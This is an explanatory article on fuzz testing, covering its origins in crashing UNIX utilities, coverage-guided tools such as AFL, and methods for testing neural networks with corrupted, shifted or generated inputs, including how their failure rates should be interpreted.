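# Fuzz testing of neural networks with distribution-shifted inputs

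## Fuzzing ordinary software, and what a neural network changes

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is an automated way to test software by running a program on many generated or altered inputs and recording those that make it fail. Software engineers have used it since the late 1980s, mainly to find crashes and security holes. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, a fuzz test of an image classifier might blur ten thousand labelled photographs and report the percentage the classifier gets wrong.

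That percentage is easy to produce but harder to interpret, because a wrong label may not be a fault in the network. If a photograph is blurred, the blur may have wiped out the detail that anyone would need to label it. Fuzzing was designed for ordinary software such as text editors, where a crash is a fault whatever input caused it.

### Random characters and crashing programs

*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis on fuzzing tools, dates the practice of feeding random input to programs to the punch cards of the 1950s. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, later named it. Miller (2008) recalls in *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* that he was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm in the autumn of 1988. Rain caused noise on the line, which added stray characters to his commands and crashed common UNIX utilities,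 the small programs that come with that operating system. Miller made the problem a project for his graduate course. Three groups of students attempted it, but only one, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, crashed any programs.

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes tests of 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. A program called fuzz generated a stream of up to 100,000 random characters, and a script fed the stream to one utility after another. After each run, the script checked for a core file, the memory dump that UNIX leaves when a program crashes. One version of UNIX received only a token test. On each of the other six, between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung. Many of these failures had mundane causes. For example, one utility copied incoming characters into a fixed-length array without checking whether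 the array was full.

The experiment took little work because of its oracle, the rule that decides whether the output on a test input is a failure. Miller and colleagues sorted every run into crash, hang or normal termination, and they could get the result from the operating system. Nobody had to work out what an equation formatter should print when it receives 100,000 random characters, because crashing is never acceptable. The researchers did not check the output of programs that terminated normally, so the oracle missed every wrong answer from those programs.

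The highest failure rate, 33 percent on a Hewlett-Packard machine, means that 25 of 75 utilities failed in the tests. It is not the share of random streams that caused a failure, or the chance that an ordinary user would see a crash. A failure rate means little until the tester states the population of tests. Miller and colleagues did not claim more than this, and wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a given program.

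*Fuzz Revisited*, by Miller, Koski and colleagues, reported in 1995 that the systems the group had tested five years earlier had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates. In 2000 the group tested Windows programs by sending them random mouse and keyboard events, each valid in itself. Miller and Cooksey report that at least 45 percent of the programs tested on Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 crashed or hung.

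### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Random input rarely gets far into a program. A JPEG decoder, for example, rejects any file that does not begin with the right two bytes, so almost every random file runs only the few lines that print an error message. The usual remedy is to guide the search by coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code a set of tests has run.

American fuzzy lop (AFL), which Zalewski (2014) announced in *(kind of) new tool*, a message to a security mailing list, made this approach popular. The tool starts from a queue of seed inputs, the existing files from which it makes altered ones. It then repeats a loop that Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, sets out:

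1. Take the next file from the queue and trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
2. Make many mutations of it, each an automatic change such as a flipped bit, a small number added to a byte, or a piece of another file spliced in.
3. Run the program on every mutated file. Counting code, inserted when the program was compiled, records each jump from one block of instructions to another.
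4. If a mutated file causes a jump that no earlier file caused, add it to the queue, where it becomes a seed in its turn. Otherwise discard it.

Files that crash or hang the program go into separate folders for a person to examine.

A toy example in the documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a similar tool for testing software libraries, shows why the fourth step matters so much. The example program crashes only if its input begins with "HI!", and it checks the three characters one at a time. A generator of random three-byte strings has one chance in 256 × 256 × 256, or about 16.8 million, of producing "HI!" on each attempt. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the three bytes one at a time, because any string that begins with H passes the first check and reaches a new line of code. The fuzzer saves that string and mutates it until it eventually produces one that begins with HI. In the sample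 run, the fuzzer had saved four inputs with new coverage by its 1,696th attempt, and it went on to find the crash.

The same mechanism works on real file formats. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a JPEG decoder and a single seed, a text file containing the word "hello". The fuzzer found the correct first byte, then the second, and after about six hours on an eight-core computer it had built a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. The post also explains that coverage gives no guidance when a program compares a long password in one step, because a nearly correct guess reaches no more code than a completely wrong one.

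AFL++'s *Technical Details*, design notes that its maintainers now mark as outdated, compares AFL's guided fuzzing with unguided fuzzing on one program, GNU patch. Starting from a dummy text file, unguided fuzzing reached 265 distinct jumps, while AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of cycles. In a second experiment, which started from a valid file, unguided fuzzing reached 1,409 jumps and found no crashes, while AFL reached 2,040 and found one. These are the tool's own figures for a single target, and they mostly measure code reached. A difference of one crash is weak evidence about how well either method finds bugs. Coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs, because a test must execute a faulty line to expose the fault but can execute it without doing so.

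Fuzzers of this kind now run continuously on much of the world's open-source software. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Yet GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* notes that serious vulnerabilities remain in some projects enrolled in the service for years. A fuzzer's failure to find bugs does not prove that a program is correct, even when the oracle is reliable and engineers understand the coverage measure well.

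Engineers can also catch errors that would not crash a program by themselves. Zalewski suggests that developers add checks that abort the program when, for example, two arithmetic libraries give different results for the same numbers, or when compressing and then decompressing a file changes it. Developers can use such checks to find some errors without knowing the correct output in advance.

### Training, generalisation and shift

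A neural network computes its output by repeating a simple calculation. In the standard form that Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define, the network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values v₁, v₂, … from the previous layer by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds a constant b, and (in the most common design) replaces a negative result with zero:

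u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …  and  v = max(0, u)

The last layer of a classifier omits the replacement step and has one neuron for each possible label. The network outputs the label whose neuron has the largest value.

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary weights, runs the network on labelled examples, and adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the average error. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them afterwards as a test set. The standard justification for this procedure assumes that the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, written P(x, y), which describes how often each input x occurs with each correct answer y. If the assumption holds, the error on the test set estimates the error on further draws from the same distribution.

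Generalisation is correct performance on inputs not used in training, and a claim about it needs to specify the distribution those inputs come from. A network trained on daytime street scenes may generalise well to other daytime scenes but badly to night scenes, and a test set of daytime scenes would measure only its daytime performance.

When the inputs that a network meets later follow a different distribution from its training data, there is a distribution shift. It takes several forms, which a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can illustrate:

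- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The hospital buys a new scanner that produces paler images, which radiologists read just as they read the old ones. In symbols, P(x) changes and P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, does not.
- **Label shift:** the frequencies of the classes change. In winter a larger share of patients has pneumonia, although the disease looks the same on the image as it did in summer. P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not.
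- **Concept shift:** the correct answer changes. Specialists lower the threshold for the diagnosis, so an image that counted as healthy last year now counts as pneumonia. P(y | x) itself changes.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. The term describes a single input, whereas distribution shift describes a whole population, so a distribution can shift without any input being out-of-distribution. The winter patients, for example, shift the distribution even though each of their X-rays is ordinary on its own.

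Most fuzz tests of networks create an artificial covariate shift. The tester blurs or darkens a labelled image and assumes label preservation, meaning that the mutation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Such a test cannot measure errors caused by concept shift, because it scores the network against the old answers. It also does not reproduce a label shift unless the tester changes how many seeds come from each class.

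### What breaks when the program is a network

Fuzzing a model's inputs bears on generalisation, unlike two other practices that share the name. Engineers also fuzz the software libraries that run models to find ordinary programming errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) reports 42 previously unknown bugs in the widely used libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Some researchers also use the word for adding random noise to a model's weights or activations (the values that its neurons compute), which tests the model's tolerance of internal disturbance.

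When the target is the model itself, testers can no longer rely on crashes to reveal wrong outputs. A classifier picks the largest of its output values, and there is always a largest value, so it will return a label for a clear photograph, a ruined one or a screen of random dots without crashing. General-purpose oracles still catch program crashes and arithmetic errors, but as Lamarr Institute's *Fuzzy testing for AI systems* explains, an oracle for wrong predictions usually has to fit the particular application and often takes expert knowledge to devise. The common shortcut is to reuse the seed's label, which works as long as the mutation preserves that label. If it doesn't, the test may record a failure when the network's prediction is correct.

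Code coverage also loses most of its value. Huang and colleagues use a small example network with two inputs, three neurons in the next layer and all constants set to zero. The input (0, 1) gives those neurons the values 1, −2 and 1, which become 1, 0 and 1 after the network replaces negative values with zero. The input (1, 0) gives 4, 0 and −1, which become 4, 0 and 0. The third neuron is active only for the first input, but the computer carries out the same six multiplications in the same order both times. Full-sized networks behave in much the same way. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the underlying software does contain branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which is fixed by the network's design, rather than on the input's values. A fuzzer such as AFL would therefore reach little new code after the first few inputs and would have almost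 no basis for keeping one mutated image over another. Researchers have proposed substitutes based on the network's internal values, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates.

It is also unclear which inputs to a neural network are legal. JPEG has a published standard, and a decoder can reject a file that violates it. A UNIX utility should survive any string of characters, so every crash counts as a failure. But no standard defines how faint or distorted a 7 may become before it falls outside a digit classifier's task. Odena and Goodfellow restrict mutated images to the correct dimensions and range of pixel values. A computer can check this rule, but random dots also satisfy it. Testers want valid inputs, which a competent person would still recognise as belonging to the task, and that requires a judgement about meaning. The Lamarr Institute warns that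 a model's intended domain is often only vaguely defined, and that tests outside it waste resources and reveal errors irrelevant to the model's quality.

Perhaps the most important difference for anyone reading the results is that testers of a neural network report a failure rate rather than a list of bugs. Miller's students could trace most crashes to a faulty piece of code and propose a repair, so each bug they listed was useful however many they found. A network that is 98 percent accurate already gets one ordinary test image in fifty wrong, so one more error on an altered image is not much of a discovery, and there is no single line to repair. The failure rate also depends on the testers' own choices, since the same network will usually fail more often with a heavier blur.

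## How a fuzz test of a neural network runs

A fuzz test of a network follows the same loop as AFL, except that the tester has to replace the parts that depend on crashes and lines of code. In pseudocode, a typical test looks like this:

```
pool = labelled seed inputs
repeat until the budget ends:
    parent = choose an input from the pool
    child  = mutate(parent)
    output = network(child)
    if oracle(parent, child, output) is "failure":
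        record parent, mutation, strength, expected label, output
    if child produced new behaviour:
        add child to the pool
```

The budget is a number of hours or mutated inputs. The check for new behaviour usually compares the network's internal values on a mutated input with those from earlier inputs. The rest of the loop is the same whichever comparison the tester picks.

The fuzzer can choose each parent at random. Odena and Goodfellow found in 2018 that this worked acceptably in their tool, TensorFuzz, but that favouring recent additions was faster. They reasoned that mutating a recent input is more likely to produce something new, so they gave each input in the pool a weight of e^(tₖ − t), where t is the current time and tₖ is the time at which the input joined the pool. An input is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be the next parent as one that joined a step earlier.

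Unlike a text editor, a network can process many inputs at once on a graphics processor, so fuzzers mutate and run images in batches. Some operations on this hardware are not exactly repeatable, so the same input can give slightly different internal values on two runs. TensorFuzz handles this by allowing such an input to be added to the pool twice. A tester who finds a failure should rerun the input before relying on the result.

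### One handwritten 7 in the loop

Suppose the network reads handwritten digits and the seed is a 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 digit images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network labels the seed correctly. Three passes through the loop might leave the following log (the values are invented):

| Image | Parent | Mutation | Strength | Expected label | Output | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
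| 1 | seed | rotation | 6 degrees | 7 | 7 | yes |
| 2 | image 1 | brightness | +40 out of 255 | 7 | 7 | no |
| 3 | image 1 | blur | 5 × 5 pixels | 7 | 1 | yes |

The fuzzer keeps image 1, discards image 2 and records image 3 as a failure. Image 3 is both rotated and blurred because its parent was already rotated. The log therefore has to list both the parent and the mutation so that the failing image can be rebuilt.

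The failure rate depends on whether it is calculated over mutated images or seeds. One of the three mutated images failed (33 percent), and the only seed led to a failure (100 percent). The mutated images are also not a random sample of rotated and blurred digits, since image 3 would not exist if the fuzzer had discarded image 1.

The oracle supplies the expected label for image 3, and nobody has checked that the image still shows a 7. Researchers have built oracles for neural networks from relations between outputs, disagreement between models, and properties that every output should have.

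### Relations between outputs

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change when its input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving software, gives a formal definition, which in simpler notation is:

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))  for every input i

Here p is the program, f is the change to the input and g is the matching change to the output. A programmer can check a sine function against the relation sin(−x) = −sin(x) without knowing the sine of any number. For the digit, f is a rotation by a few degrees and g leaves the label unchanged, because a slightly rotated 7 is still a 7.

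*DeepEvolution* (2019) describes the result as a partial oracle. A broken sine function that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x). Similarly, a network that reads both the upright and the rotated 7 as a 1 satisfies its relation and passes the test. Testers can avoid this by starting only from seeds that the network labels correctly, but the test then covers only inputs near those seeds.

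Relations are harder to state when the output is a number rather than a label. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images, all of them high-ranking entries in a public self-driving competition. The mutations included blur, fog, rain, changes of brightness and rotation. The simplest relation would require the same angle before and after the mutation. A car can safely take slightly different angles, however, so a strict rule raises many false alarms, while a loose rule misses real errors. Tian and colleagues settled on a tolerance:

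(human driver's angle − network's angle on the mutated image)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a number that the tester chooses. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. One of the networks, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06, so setting λ to 1 allows an error of about 6 degrees, and setting it to 4 allows about 12. The number of failures therefore depends on both λ and the network's original accuracy. The least accurate of the three networks had an MSE of 0.10, which allows an error of about 8 degrees when λ is 1. It would pass on some images where Chauffeur would fail with the same error, so failure counts under this rule are not a fair way to rank the networks.

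Tian and colleagues reported thousands of erroneous behaviours. The network's mean squared error was 0.41 on the mutated images that broke the relation, against 0.035 on the images they came from. Part of that gap arises because the rule selects images with large errors. Tian and colleagues also warn that not every violation is a fault. They rotated images by 3 to 30 degrees, and a 30-degree rotation may change the correct steering angle.

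### Mutations that are too small or too large

A metamorphic relation holds only while the mutation is mild, but mild mutations rarely cause failures because the new image is almost the same as the old one. Very large mutations cause more failures, but more of the failing images are meaningless. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) describe this trade-off in *DeepHunter* and build a fuzzer around it.

Repetition makes the problem worse. A fuzzer mutates images that it has already mutated, so five harmless rotations of 10 degrees can add up to a rotation of 50. DeepHunter has eight transformations. Four of them change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and the other four move the picture's contents (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). It mutates an image as follows:

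1. Pick a transformation and its strength at random. If the image has already undergone a shift, scaling, shear or rotation, pick only from contrast, brightness, blur and noise.
2. Apply the transformation and compare the result with a reference image. The reference is the original seed, or the seed after its one geometric change, so that the pixels of the two images line up.
3. Accept the new image if it differs from the reference in only a few pixels, or if no pixel differs by much.
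4. Otherwise try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, return the image unchanged.

Two settings between 0 and 1, α and β, define the limits in the third step. If the share of changed pixels is below α, each of those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, each must change by less than β × 255, where 255 is the full range from black to white. For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a mutation of a 784-pixel MNIST digit may change up to 78 pixels by any amount, or any number of pixels by less than 51 each.

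This rule only roughly measures whether an image keeps its meaning. A stroke ten pixels long and three thick covers 30 pixels, so under these settings the rule would accept a new one that turns a 1 into a 7. DeepHunter's transformations are very unlikely to draw such a stroke, so keeping the label correct depends as much on the choice of transformations as on the pixel limits. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that a single transformation at their chosen strengths preserves the meaning.

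The surrounding loop is close to the pseudocode above, with a few refinements. The pool holds batches of images rather than single images. The fuzzer always accepts a new batch when its turn comes, but the probability of acceptance falls each time the batch is used, down to a fixed minimum. Within a batch, the fuzzer makes more attempts on images that are still far from their pixel limits. It records failing images but does not return them to the pool, so it does not produce many variants of the same failure from them.

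Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on seven image classifiers, starting from images that each classifier labelled correctly. They gave each run 24 hours and repeated the runs with six different checks for new behaviour. On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, the runs produced about 700 to 3,300 distinct failing images, depending on the check. Dividing each count by the number of mutated images the fuzzer tried would give a failure rate.

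A fuzzer's search can stall when its mutations are too small. With one of the six checks, the fuzzer stopped finding new behaviour on the classifier ResNet-20 after 24 batches. From then on it could no longer build on its own mutated images, so every new image was one mutation away from an image already in the pool. The fuzzer found no failures with this check, but between 6,100 and 7,900 with each of the other five on the same network. A tester who saw only the first run might have wrongly concluded that the network was robust.

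Xie and colleagues also used the generated images to compare versions of LeNet-5 saved at different stages of training. They made the images by fuzzing a version saved after 45 passes through the training data, and kept only those that this version labelled correctly. Versions saved after 10 and 30 passes scored 98.3 and 98.9 percent on the ordinary test set, but 88.4 and 96.9 percent on one set of fuzzed images. The gap between them grew from 0.6 to 8.5 percentage points, though it was only 2.3 points when the fuzzer used a different check for new behaviour. The 45-pass version would score 100 percent because of how the images were selected, so they can't be used to measure how much better it is than the other two.

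### Disagreement between models

A tester who has several networks for the same task can compare their outputs instead of stating a relation. Software engineers call this differential testing and, according to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), had already used it on ordinary programs that lacked a reference for the correct output. If one network steers left and two steer right on the same image, at least one is probably wrong, and the tester can detect this without labeling the image.

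Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied the idea to 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. Their method does not mutate at random. It starts from an unlabelled seed to which all three networks give the same label, c, and picks one network as the odd one out. It then adjusts the image step by step to increase this quantity:

(the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the output of one inactive neuron)

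The first two terms favour inputs on which the networks' outputs differ, and the third favours inputs that trigger behaviour the tests have not yet exercised. At each step, the method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total and changes the image in the direction that raises it. This calculation requires access to the networks' weights, which a random fuzzer does not need. Restrictions on the changes keep the images plausible. In most of the image tests, for example, the method could only make the whole picture lighter or darker. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

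With 2,000 seeds in each run, the method found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for the three digit networks and between 1,969 and 1,996 for three classifiers of general photographs. Pei and colleagues caution that the number of disagreements is not a good measure of test quality for images, because tiny changes to one image can create many more disagreements with the same cause. The method also searches for images that lie between the networks' decision boundaries. Some may be ambiguous, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, and a disagreement over one of these is not clearly an error by either network.

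This oracle's main weakness is that it misses any error all the networks share. If all three digit classifiers label a 7 as a 1, the method records nothing. Shared errors are plausible here, since the networks belong to one family of designs and learned from the same 60,000 images. Majority voting, which Pei and colleagues used to label new training images automatically, counts the correct network as wrong if the other two make the same mistake.

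Disagreements also become harder to find as the networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on slightly different data. The method needed about 257 steps on average to find a disagreement when 10,000 of the 60,000 training images differed, and about 616 when 100 differed. When only one differed, it found none within 1,000 steps. Finding no disagreement between two similar networks is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

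### Properties that every output should have

A tester can also state a property that no output should violate, such as "the network never returns NaN". NaN, short for "not a number", is the code computers use for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. This oracle is the most similar to checking for a crash, because the computer can check it without a label, a second network or a judgement about the image. It is also narrow, since a network that answers 3 to every image never violates the property.

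In the first of three experiments with TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow looked for numerical errors in a network they had trained to read MNIST digits. They deliberately used a badly written formula for its training error so that arithmetic failures were possible. The network reached 98 percent accuracy, and no image in the MNIST dataset triggered a NaN ("not a number"). TensorFuzz then added random noise to images, starting from random seeds, and found a numerical error in all 10 runs. An unguided random search tried 100,000 samples from each of 10 starting points and found none.

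The clear difference between ten successes and none supports the claim that saving inputs that produced new behaviour helped. But Odena and Goodfellow planted the fault, and they tested only one small network. The result also concerns arithmetic rather than generalisation, because a network can return a valid number for every image and still misread the digits.

The second experiment used disagreement between two versions of a network as the oracle. Developers often quantise a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, so that it runs on a phone or a cheaper chip. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and made a copy with all weights and activations cut to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same label for all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then searched around individual test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For about 70 percent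 of the test images it tried, it found a nearby image on which the two versions disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

The 70 percent is the share of seed images for which the fuzzer found at least one disagreement among many mutations, not the compressed network's failure rate. The share of mutated images that caused a disagreement could be far smaller. This result is compatible with the agreement on 10,000 ordinary test images, because the fuzzer deliberately searched for disagreements around such images. For most of the seeds tried, agreement on the test set did not extend to every mutation. The experiment does not estimate how often a user would encounter a disagreement.

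If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.4 lets each pixel change by two-fifths of the range from black to white. Odena and Goodfellow write that nearly all images within the limit still have an unambiguous class, but they don't report checking this with people. Xie and colleagues offer some support for the main finding. They cut some or all of the weights in their own networks to 16 bits and ran images that DeepHunter had already generated. In every case, these images exposed at least minor differences that the original seeds had not.

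In the third experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a small language model on a collection of Shakespeare's writing to produce text one character at a time. The fuzzer deleted, added or replaced single characters in the opening text given to the model. The stated properties were that the model should not repeat a word too many times in a row or produce any of ten forbidden words. Language models normally choose each character partly at random, so the researchers reset the random number generator before every run to keep the randomness the same.

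TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours. Both made the model repeat words, so guidance is not always necessary to find a violation. TensorFuzz also got the model to produce six of the ten forbidden words, while random search got only one. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's because each method ran only once, and luck could explain part of the difference.

These figures come from the 2018 preprint. Odena and Goodfellow published a later version with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. It combines the fuzzer with property-based testing, in which a programmer states properties that a function should satisfy and the system automatically generates tests of them. Its applications go beyond planted faults and include finding broken loss functions (the formulas that measure a network's error during training) in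 popular public code and improving the performance of TensorFlow. The notes that accompany Odena and Goodfellow's code still describe the tool as a prototype.

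## How shifted inputs are made and how the shift is measured

The images a fuzzer ends up with depend on the path of its search, so the network's failure rate on them is hard to relate to any particular kind of input. To find out how a network performs under a distribution shift, a tester has to define the shifted inputs and, ideally, measure how far they are from the training data.

### Fixed corruptions at graded strengths

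The simplest method applies a fixed set of corruptions to existing images, with no search. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption: three of noise, four of blur, four of weather and lighting, and four digital effects such as pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered versions of every photograph. Some corruptions vary randomly between images (each photograph gets its own fog pattern, for example), but every network receives the same finished images.

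Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images that a network gets wrong for corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be the same figure for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The network's corruption error for c is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. They note that any reference model would work, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE equals the plain average error.

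Here is a small case with two corruptions and invented error percentages:

| Corruption | Network | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | AlexNet | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Fog | Network A | 25 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 245 |
| Brightness | AlexNet | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 275 |
| Brightness | Network A | 25 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 39 | 154 |

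Network A's corruption error is 245/350 = 70 percent for fog and 154/275 = 56 percent for brightness, so its mCE over the two is 63 percent. On average, it got about 40 percent of the images wrong. The mCE is higher because it expresses those errors as a share of AlexNet's, which means it can also exceed 100 percent. In the 2019 tests, a small network called SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8 against 43.5 percent) but had an mCE of 104.4 percent.

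A network that is more accurate on clean images will usually have a lower mCE even if corruption harms it just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error at every level before dividing. If the clean errors in the example are 24 percent for network A and 44 percent for AlexNet, the relative score for fog is (245 − 120)/(350 − 220), or 96 percent. Nearly all of network A's advantage in fog came from its better accuracy on clean images. Similarly, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Larger networks of the period did better on both scores.

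These results are now mainly of historical interest. Many current models are trained on large collections of web images that already contain blur, noise and heavy compression, so researchers have built LAION-C, a set of less familiar distortions. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because fog is no longer a shift for a network trained on it. Published scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to the networks. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, and reports the plain average error alongside the mCE.

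### Searching the latent space of a generative model

A generative model can produce new images, whereas a corruption can only alter existing ones. The model has learned to turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The space of all such vectors is its latent space. A small change to the vector might thicken a digit's stroke or change its slant, which would otherwise take coordinated changes to many pixels.

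Testers use several kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. Training pushes each dimension of the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random vectors into images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt.

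SINVAD, the tool presented in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, searches the latent space of a VAE. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran one search procedure on all three designs:

1. Start from a latent vector z whose image the classifier labels correctly. Make 25 variants z + δε, where ε is random noise and δ is the step size.
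2. Decode the variants into images and run the classifier on them. Score each image by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class. A negative score is a misclassification and ends the search.
3. Otherwise, keep the 10 vectors with the lowest scores, splice pairs of them together and add noise to make new variants. Double δ if the best score has not improved, and reset it if it has.
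4. Repeat up to 250 times, keeping every number within the range observed for that generative model.

With a VAE trained on MNIST and a small initial step, the search found a misclassified image for 4 of 99 seeds. With an initial step ten times larger, it found one for all 99. The classifier and seeds were the same, so the increase from 4 to 100 percent is due to the tester's choice of step size. Human assessors did not accept all of the resulting images as valid digits with the seed's label. Like TensorFuzz's 70 percent, both figures are percentages of seeds, not of generated images.

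The choice of generator also affects how many images are usable and how quickly they can be made. When Maryam and colleagues generated 100 teddy bear images with each model, the classifier recognised 14 of the VAE's, 85 of the GAN's and 87 of the diffusion model's, so a test using the VAE would have only 14 usable seeds. But the VAE took less than a third of a millisecond to produce a digit, while the diffusion model took almost a second, a serious drawback in a search that may need thousands of images per seed. Maryam and colleagues conclude that VAEs are sufficient for simple data such as MNIST, while diffusion models work better for detailed photographs.

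### From common to rare inputs

Under the standard normal distribution used for a VAE's latent space, vectors far from the centre are rare. In two dimensions, the chance that a random vector lies farther than r from the centre is e^(−r²/2), which is 61 percent for r = 1, 14 percent for r = 2 and about 1 percent for r = 3. If the VAE has learned the training data well, vectors far from the centre should decode into feature combinations that are rare in that data, such as a very thick and steeply slanted zero. With many dimensions, vectors very close to the centre are also rare, because every coordinate has to be near zero at once. Most vectors then lie in a shell around the centre.

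Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, used this geometry to generate tests of a chosen rarity. Their method borrows combinatorial interaction testing from ordinary software engineering, where testers use it when a program has too many combinations of settings to try them all. It works as follows:

1. Divide each latent dimension into intervals of equal probability. With 20 intervals, each holds 5 percent of the distribution.
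2. Choose a region by its distance from the centre, such as the shell that contains the common 99 percent of vectors.
3. Build a covering array, a list of tests in which every feasible combination of intervals from any three dimensions appears at least once.
4. Pick a latent vector that fits each row of the array, moving it if necessary so that it lies in the chosen region, and decode it into an image.

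The VAE for MNIST had nine useful dimensions, so trying every combination of intervals would take 20⁹ tests, or 512 billion. Covering every combination of intervals for any three dimensions takes far fewer. There are 84 ways to choose three dimensions out of nine and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, which makes at most 672,000 combinations to cover. Each test covers 84 of them, so 14,658 tests were enough for the common region.

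Dola and colleagues trained two networks on each of five datasets and counted a failure whenever the two disagreed. For the driving and runway data, where the output is an angle, the networks disagreed if their outputs differed in sign and by more than 5 percent of the range. The table compares the common 99 percent of the latent distribution with a rare region that holds about one random vector in 10,000. The counts are averages over ten runs.

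| Dataset | Disagreements, common region | Disagreements, rare region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
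| Udacity (simulated driving) | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

The rate rose with rarity on four of the five datasets, and almost fourfold on MNIST. Random sampling could hardly have produced this comparison, because in an hour it drew 1.5 billion MNIST vectors and covered only 88 percent of the combinations in the rare region. CIT4DNN covered all of them in 74 seconds.

The increase does not necessarily mean that the networks make more mistakes on rare digits, since some disagreements may come from ambiguous images. Dola and colleagues checked realism only for images from the common region, and they expect images from far enough out to stop resembling the training data. The flat result on the driving data is also hard to interpret, because the VAE was much weaker there. Only 27 percent of real driving images had a generated image close by, compared with 75 percent for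 MNIST. Vectors that are rare in that latent space may not correspond to rare driving scenes.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticizes CIT4DNN for targeting rare inputs rather than a model's weaknesses, which it may therefore fail to expose. This is a drawback for finding many failures but an advantage for studying how failures vary with rarity, because CIT4DNN selects tests without using the network's output.

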